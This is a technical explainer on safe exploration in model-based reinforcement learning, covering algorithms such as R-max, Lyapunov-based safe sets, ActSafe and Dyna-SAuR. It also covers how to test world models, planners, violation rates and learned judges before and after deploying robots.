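Two classic algorithms, Kearns and Singh's E³ and Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max, count how often the agent has tried each state-action pair and treat a pair as known after a fixed number of tries. E³ computes one plan that earns reward among the known pairs and another that reaches an unknown pair quickly, and follows the first only if its reward is close to the best possible. R-max needs only one plan because it assumes that every unknown pair leads to the maximum reward forever. With either algorithm, the agent either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of trying an unknown pair, so it learns efficiently.

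The same optimism makes these algorithms dangerous. R-max assigns the maximum reward to driving off the ledge until the cart has tried it often enough. If that takes ten tries and each of the 20 positions has a drop on the same side, the cart may drive off that side up to 200 times. Abbeel and Ng showed that a good teacher can make such exploration unnecessary, but they only guarantee that the agent will roughly match the teacher. An agent that has to do better, or work where nobody has demonstrated anything, still has to explore.

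### Why safety needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, A or B. One wrecks a machine and the other is harmless, but the agent has no data to tell it which is which. If it presses A with probability q, it wrecks the machine with probability q if A is the harmful button and 1 − q if B is. One of these probabilities is at least 50%, so no way of choosing is safe in both cases. With ten buttons, only one of them harmless, the risk in the worst case is at least 90%.

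Now suppose the agent knows that A is harmless. It can press A for ever, but this tells it nothing about B unless the two buttons are related in some way. The agent therefore needs a safe place to start and a reason to think that what it learns there applies to actions it has not tried. Engineers can supply this knowledge in several forms:

- **A known safe policy.** It may be safe only in a small region. For example, an engineer can often design a controller from a rough physical model that is accurate near the normal operating point.
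- **Initial data.** Recordings from an expert, an existing controller or a supervised trial let the engineer fit a model that is accurate somewhere.
- **Smoothness of the dynamics.** If a small change in the state or action can change the outcome only by a limited amount, a safe result is evidence about similar actions.

To explore safely, the agent needs both a safe policy to start from and a smooth system. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that in a discontinuous system, even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

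### Growing the safe set

Most methods for safe exploration follow the same scheme:

1. Start with a set of states and actions known to be safe.
2. Within this set, choose the action whose outcome is most uncertain, provided that the agent can return safely afterwards.
3. Carry it out, record the result and return.
4. Refit the model, add whatever the new data show to be safe, and repeat from step 2.

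Suppose the cart has to learn how fast it can drive when it has 1 m to stop. From 0.5 m/s it stops within 0.25 m, and the engineer knows that the stopping distance rises by at most 3 m for each extra 1 m/s. At a higher speed v, the cart needs at most 0.25 + 3(v − 0.5) metres, which stays within 1 m for speeds up to 0.75 m/s. The cart tries 0.75 m/s, the allowed speed with the least certain stopping distance, and stops in 0.56 m. Repeating the calculation from this measurement allows 0.90 m/s, and a measurement at that speed allows 0.96 m/s. The steps shrink as the speed approaches the true limit of 1 m/s, and the cart never goes over the edge.

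If each measurement could be wrong by 0.1 m, allowing for the error would limit the cart to about 0.95 m/s. This is a small loss, but a wrong assumption about smoothness can be disastrous. If the engineer believed the stopping distance rose by at most 1 m for each extra 1 m/s, the first calculation would allow 1.25 m/s. The cart would need 1.56 m to stop and would go over the edge on its first experiment.

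### The Gaussian-process version

Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this scheme into a method for learning a transition model. They start with a known part, such as a simple physical model, and use a Gaussian process to learn its unknown error from measurements. They define safety through the region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy brings the system to its goal without leaving the set. For a pendulum balanced upright by a weak motor, this region excludes states where the pendulum has tipped too far for the motor to lift it back.

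To find the region, they use a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers v in all states where v is at most c, apart from the goal itself, a system that starts in one of these states never leaves them and ends up at the goal. The model's prediction is uncertain, so v must fall even in the worst case that the error bar allows:

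largest plausible v(next state) < v(current state) − grid margin

The grid margin covers the states between the points where a computer checks the condition. In an example that ignores this margin, v = x² and the system is at x = 0.5, where v is 0.25. If the model predicts a next state of 0.40 ± 0.05, the worst case is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, which is below 0.25, so the state passes. If the error bar is ± 0.15, the worst case is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, which is above 0.25, so the state fails until more data shrink the error bar.

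The agent considers only actions that keep it inside the region, and measures where the range of plausible values of v after the next step is widest. It uses the current policy as its backup. As the error bars shrink, more states pass the check, and the method also adjusts the policy to enlarge the region.

The guarantee requires a Lyapunov function, a starting policy that is safe in some region, known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and the policy can change, and error bars that contain the true values everywhere at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Under a further assumption about the smoothness of the unknown error, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the true region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the agent has explored at least as much as an ideal explorer that starts from the same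 safe set and knows, to within ε, what each safe action does to v. The exploration result assumes that the agent can reach every state in the region, which is often false in practice.

In a simulated test, the known part of the model had too low a mass for the pendulum and no friction, so the starting policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was larger and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, the tested version gives up the guarantee on exploration. It also sets the error bars at two standard deviations, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. The number of grid points to check also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 checks, but a walking robot with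 17 would need 10³⁴.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) instead plan a trajectory at every step. Each plan must end in a set where a safe action is always available, much as in a predictive safety filter. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

### ActSafe and sets of safe policies

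As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, keep a set of safe policies instead of safe states. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget d in every model that fits the data:

max over plausible models f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

Here J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π in model f. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and follows the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states and actions, using a pessimistic estimate of cost and an optimistic estimate of how much it will learn. It looks for reward only after those episodes. As and colleagues argue that optimism about reward alone isn't enough, because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and reaching it may require learning about actions that earn no reward.

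As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget, and that after finitely many episodes the agent finds a policy close to the best one reachable from the starting set. The proof requires at least one policy known to be safe before learning begins, which they suggest obtaining from a simulator or demonstrations. The budget again limits only an average, so a budget of 0.05 falls per episode permits about five falls in 100 episodes.

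In the theory, a new policy joins the safe set only if it is very similar to one already in it. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and the old policy stays one unit under the budget. Random noise moves the cart by about 0.02 m per step, and changing a steering command by some distance changes the next position by at most that distance. The new policy's commands can then differ from the old ones by only about 0.05 mm. The practical version drops this requirement and accepts any policy that passes the worst-case cost test.

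As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart with a pole. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. The same method without pessimism did, as did OPAX, an earlier algorithm that explores actively but ignores safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, because its pessimism also ruled out some good policies.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models. An untrained network can't predict what is safe, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, during which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe behaved unsafely far less than earlier methods for safe control from images, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three tasks where only reaching the goal earned a reward, it did much better than an agent that simply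 pursued reward, and it broke the constraint only once.

### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter inside the model

Eisele and colleagues call their method Dyna-SAuR. It needs neither a Lyapunov function nor a policy that is known to be safe, only a definition of failure and some initial data. One round works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven neural networks to all the data so far and update the trusted region.
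2. Train a safety filter entirely inside the model. An imagined run fails if it enters a failure state or leaves the trusted region.
3. Test the filter on new imagined runs, and keep training until these runs stop getting longer.
4. Train a control policy for the task on real and imagined steps, with the filter correcting its actions. Its reward is lower the more the filter has to correct.
5. Add the new real data and start the next round.

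Eisele and colleagues count high uncertainty as failure, as UNISafe does, but they collect new data in each round, which enlarges the trusted region and lets the next filter allow more actions. They train both policies from scratch each round so that neither retains behavior learned in an earlier, smaller region.

In each state, the filter divides the possible actions in two with a straight boundary and replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one. Its output is a vector whose direction shows which side is allowed and whose length, between 0 and 1, shows how much is forbidden. For a cart whose force ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), an output of 0.75 allows only forces of at least 0.5, while −0.25 allows forces up to 0.5. Training slightly penalizes the length, since the filter could otherwise become needlessly strict.

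The filter earns 1 point for every step that stays safe and trusted, and loses 100 points when a run fails. With later points discounted by 1% per step, the expected score Q gives a lower limit on the average time to failure:

expected steps to failure ≥ log₀.₉₉((1 − 0.01Q)/2)

For example, a score of 50 implies an average of at least 138 steps in the model, but only if the estimate of Q is right.

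Many of the imagined runs start either from states shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter can still improve, or from states in runs that earned a high reward, where an overly strict filter would do the most harm. Failures increased on both tasks when starting states were not chosen this way.

### The CartPole and Walker experiments

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation, with ten training runs per task. In CartPole, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. A jump can break the height limit well after take-off, when it is too late to prevent it, so the filter has to act early.

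| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables, controls | 4, 1 | 17, 6 |
| Failure | Cart leaves the track or pole tilts more than 24° | Body too low or too high, or torso tilts more than 52° |
| Initial data | 30,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |
| New real data per round | 40,000 steps | 40,000 steps |
| Failures during training | At most 1 per run | At least 100 times fewer than any baseline |
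| Reward | Highest of the three safe methods | Similar to PPO-Lagrangian |

On CartPole, too, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any baseline. PPO-Lagrangian learns without a model and puts an adjustable penalty on failures. DH-RL learns a filter similar to Dyna-SAuR's, but by acting in the environment. Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of model as Dyna-SAuR but has no safety measures, earned the most reward on both tasks.

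The failure counts exclude failures during collection of the initial data. These data came from a balancing controller with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one, and no safety constraint kept the robot from falling. For Walker, the initial data equal 100 rounds of later training. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because Infoprop-Dyna received the same data, while PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL, which can't learn from recordings, got the same number of practice steps before their failures counted. The result therefore applies when an engineer already has a large log, or a test rig on which falls do no harm. It doesn't show that a robot can learn to walk from nothing without falling.

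Eisele and colleagues also tested whether the model was accurate inside the trusted region. For CartPole, they compared the model's predictions with the simulator's on two grids of 6,561 states each, with 32 actions per state. In all five rounds they examined, every state-action pair inside the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well outside the region, so the filter was stricter than necessary. Running this check on a real robot would require trying the actions that the filter is meant to prevent.

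### Guarantees and failure counts

Frauenknecht and colleagues say that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee, because it only approximates a true safety filter by sampling. The evidence for it is a count of failures, which applies only to the systems tested. "At most one failure per run" is excellent for a simulated cart, but with real hardware it could still mean wrecking one machine for every machine trained.

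The proofs by Berkenkamp et al. and As et al. cover every system that meets their assumptions, including untested ones. With δ at 5%, at least 95% of learning runs would stay safe from beginning to end, which is a much stronger guarantee than 95% of steps being safe. But the data can't confirm the assumptions. If grip changes abruptly, as at the edge of a patch of ice, the proofs no longer apply. An engineer has to justify the smoothness limits from physics or from tests on similar machines.

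The experiments also follow the proofs less closely as the systems get larger. Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower error bars than their proof requires even for a pendulum, and As and colleagues replaced the calibrated model with an ensemble when working with images. For systems with more than a few state variables, the proofs mainly explain why a method is designed as it is, and the evidence that it is safe comes from counting constraint violations in experiments.

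Two papers try to relax the assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Yip and Herbert, 2026) deals with random dynamics, such as a rover skidding on unfamiliar ground. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume instead that the same action always has the same result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* uses a Gaussian process to learn which states are safe while the robot explores, and it provides probabilistic bounds on violations. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) combines optimistic exploration with a safety constraint set by adaptive conformal prediction. Adaptive conformal methods need no smoothness assumption, but they limit only the long-run share of prediction errors.

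### When the safe set stops growing

If the initial data are too narrow, the safe set may never start to grow. Dyna-SAuR's filter allows every action on one side of a boundary, so the model has to be accurate for that whole range of actions in each state. This is why Walker, with six controls, needed 4,000,000 steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a project in which the same kind of model learned to race a real one-wheeled robot from 11 minutes of driving, but that model didn't have to be accurate for half of all possible actions. Ordinary expert demonstrations, even in large numbers, are poor initial data for such a filter because they show only about one action per state. Replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones helps, if somebody can catch the mistakes.

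The set can also stop growing when it reaches a gap. Suppose the cart knows that the detour is safe and tries small variations of it. A route halfway between the detour and the ledge leads into the ravine, so the cart can't reach the ledge through small safe changes, even if the ledge itself is acceptable. ActSafe allows for this by guaranteeing only a policy close to the best one reachable from the starting set.

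In other cases, the trusted region can grow, but slowly. On CartPole, it expanded from the middle of the track to the distant goal. On Walker, it expanded less, and the reward was high but soon stopped improving, although the robot learned a way of walking that was absent from the initial data. Eisele and colleagues see this as a limitation and suggest deliberately exploring areas where the model is uncertain. Their control policy selects actions for reward, with some random noise, so it visits an uncertain area only if that area is near a rewarding route.

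More demonstrations help most at a gap, because they can provide a second starting point on the far side. If an expert drives the cart across the ledge, the model gets data there, and the safe set can grow outwards from the expert's path. Meeting the 5% risk limit still takes 59 clean crossings. The expert should also show how to stop or turn back partway, since the agent may try something new only where it has a safe way to return. Small, deliberate variations in speed and steering help the model learn what nearby actions do.

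If the filter records why it rejected each action, the engineer can use that record to decide which demonstrations to ask for. If the filter rejected an action because it predicted a failure, a demonstration will probably change nothing. If it rejected actions because the model was uncertain, and this blocks a useful route, a few demonstrations may open the route, though the expert then takes the risk instead of the agent. If even an expert can't go there safely, the engineer can make failure less harmful, for example by tethering the cart or building a copy of the ledge close to the ground.

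## Testing the model and the planner before use

Anyone approving a model-based agent should measure, in order, the model's one-step error, its error over the whole planning horizon, how well its stated uncertainty matches its actual error, and how often the complete system breaks a constraint. The first three tests mostly use recorded data, so they take little effort and can reveal a fault before it damages a machine. Only counting constraint violations measures safety directly, and it takes many runs.

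In an October 2026 review of world-model safety that cites 163 works, Wang and colleagues sort the evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence covers predictions and their uncertainty, and planning-level evidence covers the choices a planner makes with them. Behaviour-level evidence covers what happens when the agent acts, and operational-level evidence covers monitoring, intervention and updates during use. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. According to the review, many studies demonstrate a failure in a model or a plan, but few follow it through to the agent's actions and later updates.

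### One-step error on whole held-out trajectories

The engineer should hold out whole trajectories for testing instead of random steps. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so a model trained on steps 50 and 52 can predict step 51 well without having learned much. It also helps to compare the model's error with that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves, and to report the error on steps near a constraint limit separately.

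This test catches wrong units, missing inputs and models that are too simple. But a model can pass and still produce bad plans. Singh (2026) found this in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* with three versions of a world model used to steer a dot through two rooms. In the table, an error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves, and each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

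| One-step error | Success, nearby goals | Success, distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

When goals were distant, the two more accurate models overshot and on average finished further from the goal than a random policy. The least accurate model planned best, so anyone choosing a model by one-step error would have rejected it. But it also used one past frame instead of three, so accuracy may not be the cause of the difference.

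The test environment can also make results invalid. Singh first measured planning in a small replica of the rooms that a person could barely tell from the originals. In the network's representation, however, images of the replica were 25 times further from the training images than the training images were from each other, and none of the planning results were usable. Singh now measures this distance before each evaluation.

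### Error over the full planning horizon

To test the model, the engineer starts it from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions for H steps without correcting it, and compares each predicted state with the real one. This gives an error for each step ahead, which the engineer can compare with the clearance the plan keeps. The largest errors matter more than the average. If the cart has 0.25 m to spare and one in a hundred predictions for step 12 is off by 0.3 m, the margin is too small for a 20-step plan without feedback.

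The test horizon must be long enough for the task. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports that models predicting five steps ahead reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Even with the real simulator in place of the model, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away, because the planner scored plans by how close they came to the target within five steps. Accurate short predictions therefore don't show that the planner can handle a distant goal or avoid a distant hazard.

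A model that is accurate over the whole horizon for the expert's actions can still be wrong for the planner's, so the engineer has to repeat the test with plans the planner proposes.

### Plans that the planner chooses

Random plans are a poor substitute, because a planner searches for the best predicted outcome and so tends to select plans whose risk the model underestimates. Wang and colleagues recommend a paired test. From one starting state, the engineer evaluates the same set of candidate plans in the model and in an independent reference, such as a physics simulator or a staged trial. The loss from choosing with the model is then

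selection regret = U_ref(τ\*) − U_ref(τ̂)

where τ̂ is the plan the model favours, τ\* is the best plan that really meets the constraints, and U_ref is a plan's value in the reference. Suppose the cart has three candidates and a 5% limit on the risk of falling.

| Plan | Predicted risk | Measured risk | Measured points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, fast | 2% | 12% | 68 |
| Ledge, slow | 4% | 3% | 58 |
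| Detour | 0% | 0% | 40 |

The planner picks the fast crossing. This plan breaks the limit, which is the only reason its regret looks so good (58 − 68 = −10). Besides measuring lost reward, the engineer therefore has to count the unsafe plans that the model accepts. Even a perfect ranking doesn't help if the planner never proposes a safe plan, so the test should also record how often it fails to propose one.

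Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, show why average error is a poor guide to these choices. Let pⱼ be the predicted end of plan j and zⱼ its real end, with p̄ and z̄ their averages over the candidates. The error then splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

A model's prediction error has two parts, an error shared by all the plans and an error in the differences between them. Suppose two plans actually end 1.0 m and 1.4 m from the edge. One model predicts 1.3 m and 1.7 m, and another predicts 1.3 m and 1.1 m. Both have a mean squared error of 0.09 m², but the first model ranks the plans correctly because its error is the same for both, while the second reverses them. The first model is still dangerous because it overestimates the clearance by 0.3 m, so a safety test needs to check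 the predicted distances as well as the ranking.

Min and colleagues compared four kinds of world model on four tasks, with 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task. The error shared across plans was larger than the error in the differences between plans in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared error did, although it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

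### Stated uncertainty and actual error

If a model gives 90% intervals, about 90% of real outcomes should fall inside them. If it predicts a 5% risk of failure for a group of plans, about 5% of them should fail. The engineer should check this separately at each step ahead, near hazards and for the plans the planner selects, because an overall average can hide dangerous errors in particular cases. For example, if the intervals contain 855 of 900 outcomes on open ground but only 45 of 100 near the edge, overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though most outcomes near the edge fall outside the intervals.

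Wang and colleagues warn that a model calibrated over all plans may not be calibrated for the plans the planner selects. Conformal calibration has the same limitation when its examples come from random actions. A system can also pass all these checks and fail after the floor becomes slippery, because the held-out recordings were made before the change.

### Violations by the complete system

The last test runs the model, the planner and any safety filter together, in the versions that people will use. If a violation could do serious harm, the engineer can replace the hazard with a safer substitute, such as foam obstacles. The test must still keep whatever affects the risk. For example, a test at half speed is much too easy, because the cart needs four times the distance to stop at full speed.

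Before the test, the engineer should define what counts as a violation, how to rate its severity, and the unit of exposure, such as a run or an hour of operation. The engineer should also count near misses, human interventions, safe stops and completed tasks separately. Completed tasks must be counted because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping at the start of every run.

A system can pass this test because the runs were few or easy, or because the definition of a violation was incomplete. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that training inside a learned simulator is harmless, but the agent may still enter unsafe states in the real world if its reward model misses a safety requirement. In their method, a person drives a car in the learned simulator, where going onto the grass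 does no damage, and users later compare clips of the drives and give safety reasons for their preferences. It is also sensible to check a written constraint by having people look for unsafe behaviour in this way.

### Reporting the violation rate

Suppose the cart falls twice in 100 test crossings. The observed rate of 2% is under the 5% limit, but the true rate may not be. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for such counts. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate p at which two or fewer falls would have a probability of only 2.5%:

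Σ C(100, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 0, 1, 2

The engineer should report "2 falls in 100 crossings, 95% interval 0.2% to 7.0%" and not approve the cart yet. If the risk were 0.2%, two or more falls would have a probability of about 2.5%, and if it were 7.0%, two or fewer would. A test planned in advance to allow no falls needs 59 crossings to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%, and one planned to allow two needs 124.

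Many robot experiments are far smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the slightly different Wilson method to calculate intervals for ten trials. Zero events in ten trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. An engineer who wants to stop a test early needs a method designed for repeated looks at the data. The sequential comparison in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) is one such method, and it can also use graded scores instead of pass or fail.

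These intervals assume independent runs, so *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new disturbances for each run. Repeating a run with the same object adds little evidence about other objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the sample size for claims about unseen objects is the number of objects.

Pooling easy and hard cases can hide a hazard completely:

| Surface | Crossings | Falls | Rate | 95% interval |
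|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rock | 980 | 0 | 0% | 0–0.4% |
| Ice | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6–44% |
| Both | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.1–1.0% |

The pooled figure is correct for a cart that meets ice on 2% of its crossings, but on an icy day every crossing carries the 20% risk. The engineer should report the risk from each known hazard separately and approve the cart only for the conditions in which it passed.

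### Learned models as judges

Real trials are slow, so many researchers test policies inside a world model and have another model judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded. *Physical AI* points out that the result contains the errors of both models. If the world model and the planner's model learned from the same recordings, they may also share gaps. For example, if those recordings include no ice, the test can show a cart crossing ice safely when a real cart might slide.

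Some learned test environments predict success rates well. Over 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. A model with a high correlation can still be biased. By the paper's fitted lines, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 26% in *ProWorld*'s model without failure data and 19% with it. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two other world models also overrated weak policies, and *DreamTrue* (2026) traced such errors to videos in which the robot missed its grasp but the task was completed anyway. Models can also underrate policies, as one tested in *PrimeSim* (2026) did for the three strongest, by 12 to 18 points.

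A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still get the failures wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in reference environments. They also looked for pairs of similar scenes where a change, such as moving a basket, sharply lowered a policy's success rate. In one of the two simulators, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. Someone using these models to decide where a robot may work would probably allow it in too wide a range of scenes.

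Adding more AI judges may not improve a safety check. *WAtcher* (2026) asked general-purpose AI models whether proposed robot actions were dangerous. Twenty-six hazards, including nine commanded collisions of a two-armed robot, were each missed by at least eight of these judges. A purpose-built detector caught 22 of the 26. In questions about a knife near a person's hand, eight judges caught every hazard, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe cases as dangerous.

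A learned judge therefore needs its own test against real outcomes. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) checks its video judge separately from its world model, so that errors can be traced to one or the other. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. The basic idea is to run some cases both in simulation and in reality, then use the difference to correct the simulated estimate. Suppose 1% of 5,000 simulated crossings end in a fall, and 100 crossings run both ways produce six real falls and one simulated fall. The corrected estimate is 1% + 5% = 6%. The correction is only as precise as the 100 paired runs allow, so simulation saves few real runs when it predicts falls badly.

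### What current benchmarks measure

Safety-Gymnasium, which many of the methods above use, gives each simulated run a reward and a cost. In the tasks used in *SB-TRPO* (2025), touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit all add to the cost. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that safety filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training without reducing performance. On a similar set of tasks, however, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most algorithms could not stay consistently safe, because training oscillated around the cost limit. The benchmark's cost doesn't measure how severe each event was, and neither the reward nor the cost measures whether a learned model predicted the danger.

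SafeLIBERO tests robot arms in 32 simulated scenes with obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) explains that the benchmark's released code counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm in total along the three axes. This rule misses contacts that leave the obstacle in place, and it counts cases where the robot pushes another object into the obstacle. The obstacles don't move on their own, so the paper adds a test with moving ones. On SafeLIBERO's Level I, which puts the obstacles near the target, *SafeDojo*'s average share of runs that finished the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method.

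Benchmarks for world models mostly leave out safety. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of these benchmarks, finds that the suites built for world models score predictions without carrying out the actions. *World-in-World* (2025) lets agents act on the predictions, and finds that control over the predicted outcome matters more for task success than image quality. Its main measure is task success, which doesn't include damage done during the task.

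Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that combines tests of the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery after updates. They consider testing across successive versions the largest gap at the operational level, since most studies examine a single detector or release. They reviewed a structured selection of the literature and don't claim it is complete, but a few missing papers are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

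### Changes after approval

The environment can change after the model is trained, as brakes wear, floors get wet or loads change. The most direct sign of such a change is the measured error of the model's last prediction, which Cao and Bansal use to adjust a safety filter. They tested the filter on a simulated car that moved faster in one zone than it had in training. In that zone, the filter assumed the worst state within a distance that grew with the error, and it steered the car away from an obstacle that cars with other filters hit.

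Slow drift is easier to detect by adding up the errors. Let eₜ be the latest error, k a level slightly above normal, and

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

If the cart's stopping distance is normally off by 0.02 m and k is 0.03 m, the sum stays near zero. If worn brakes raise the error to 0.05 m, the sum grows by 0.02 m per stop and reaches an alarm level of 0.10 m after five stops. The engineer can use the approval runs to set k and the alarm level so that false alarms are rare.

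A large error could come from the model, a sensor or an attack, and its size doesn't show which. Even a small error doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Designers should therefore decide in advance how the agent will respond. If the error rises moderately, the agent can slow down and widen its safety margin. It should stop if the error exceeds what the margin allows for, if a violation occurs that the tests had indicated was very unlikely, or if the backup policy is unavailable. The alarm also has to come early enough for the agent to stop. At 1 m/s the cart needs 1 m to stop, so a monitor that takes half a second to react has to detect the danger at least 1.5 m from the edge.

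Refitting the model to the new conditions can also disrupt unchanged parts of the system. Wang and colleagues note that a new encoder can invalidate the uncertainty thresholds, a new dynamics model can invalidate the safety margins, and a new cost function can invalidate the ranking of plans. Even when Singh only recalculated the stored statistics of one network layer, without changing any weights, the outcome changed in 7 of 50 planning episodes, although the prediction loss moved by less than 2%.

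The new version should therefore repeat the tests, including the old hazard cases and any discovered since, with pass marks set beforehand. It can then run in "shadow mode", making predictions and plans while the old version keeps control. The engineer should also check that they can quickly restore the old version with its own thresholds and filter. If conditions have changed so much that the old version is no longer safe either, the agent must stay stopped until the new one passes.

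### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Low one-step error, but poor plans | Wrong differences between actions; a misleading planning score | Compare several plans from the same start; collect data on the planner's own plans |
| Error grows quickly after a few steps | Small errors compound; the model trained only on single steps | Train on longer predictions; replan more often; widen the margin |
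| The model predicts success after obvious mistakes | Too few failures in the data | Add failed runs from simulation or staged trials |
| Low stated uncertainty, high measured error | Changed dynamics; all networks share an error | Slow down or stop; train on more varied conditions |
| The model predicts a violation, and it happens | The planner found no safe plan and had no fallback | Add a backup policy; improve the search |
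| No violations, but few finished tasks | Margin too wide; the filter can't distinguish safe from unsafe states | Vary the margin by place; give the filter its own encoder; add data where it blocks useful routes |
| Good results in a learned simulator, violations in reality | The simulator or judge shares the model's gaps | Run the same cases in both and correct for the difference |
| Violations concentrated in one condition | An average hid a rare hazard | Test that condition separately; exclude it from approved use until it passes |
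| Prediction error rises during use | Wear, a new surface or load, a faulty sensor | Stop, find the cause, then repair or refit and test again |
| New violations after an update | Old thresholds or margins no longer fit the model | Restore the old version if conditions still suit it; recalibrate and repeat all the tests |
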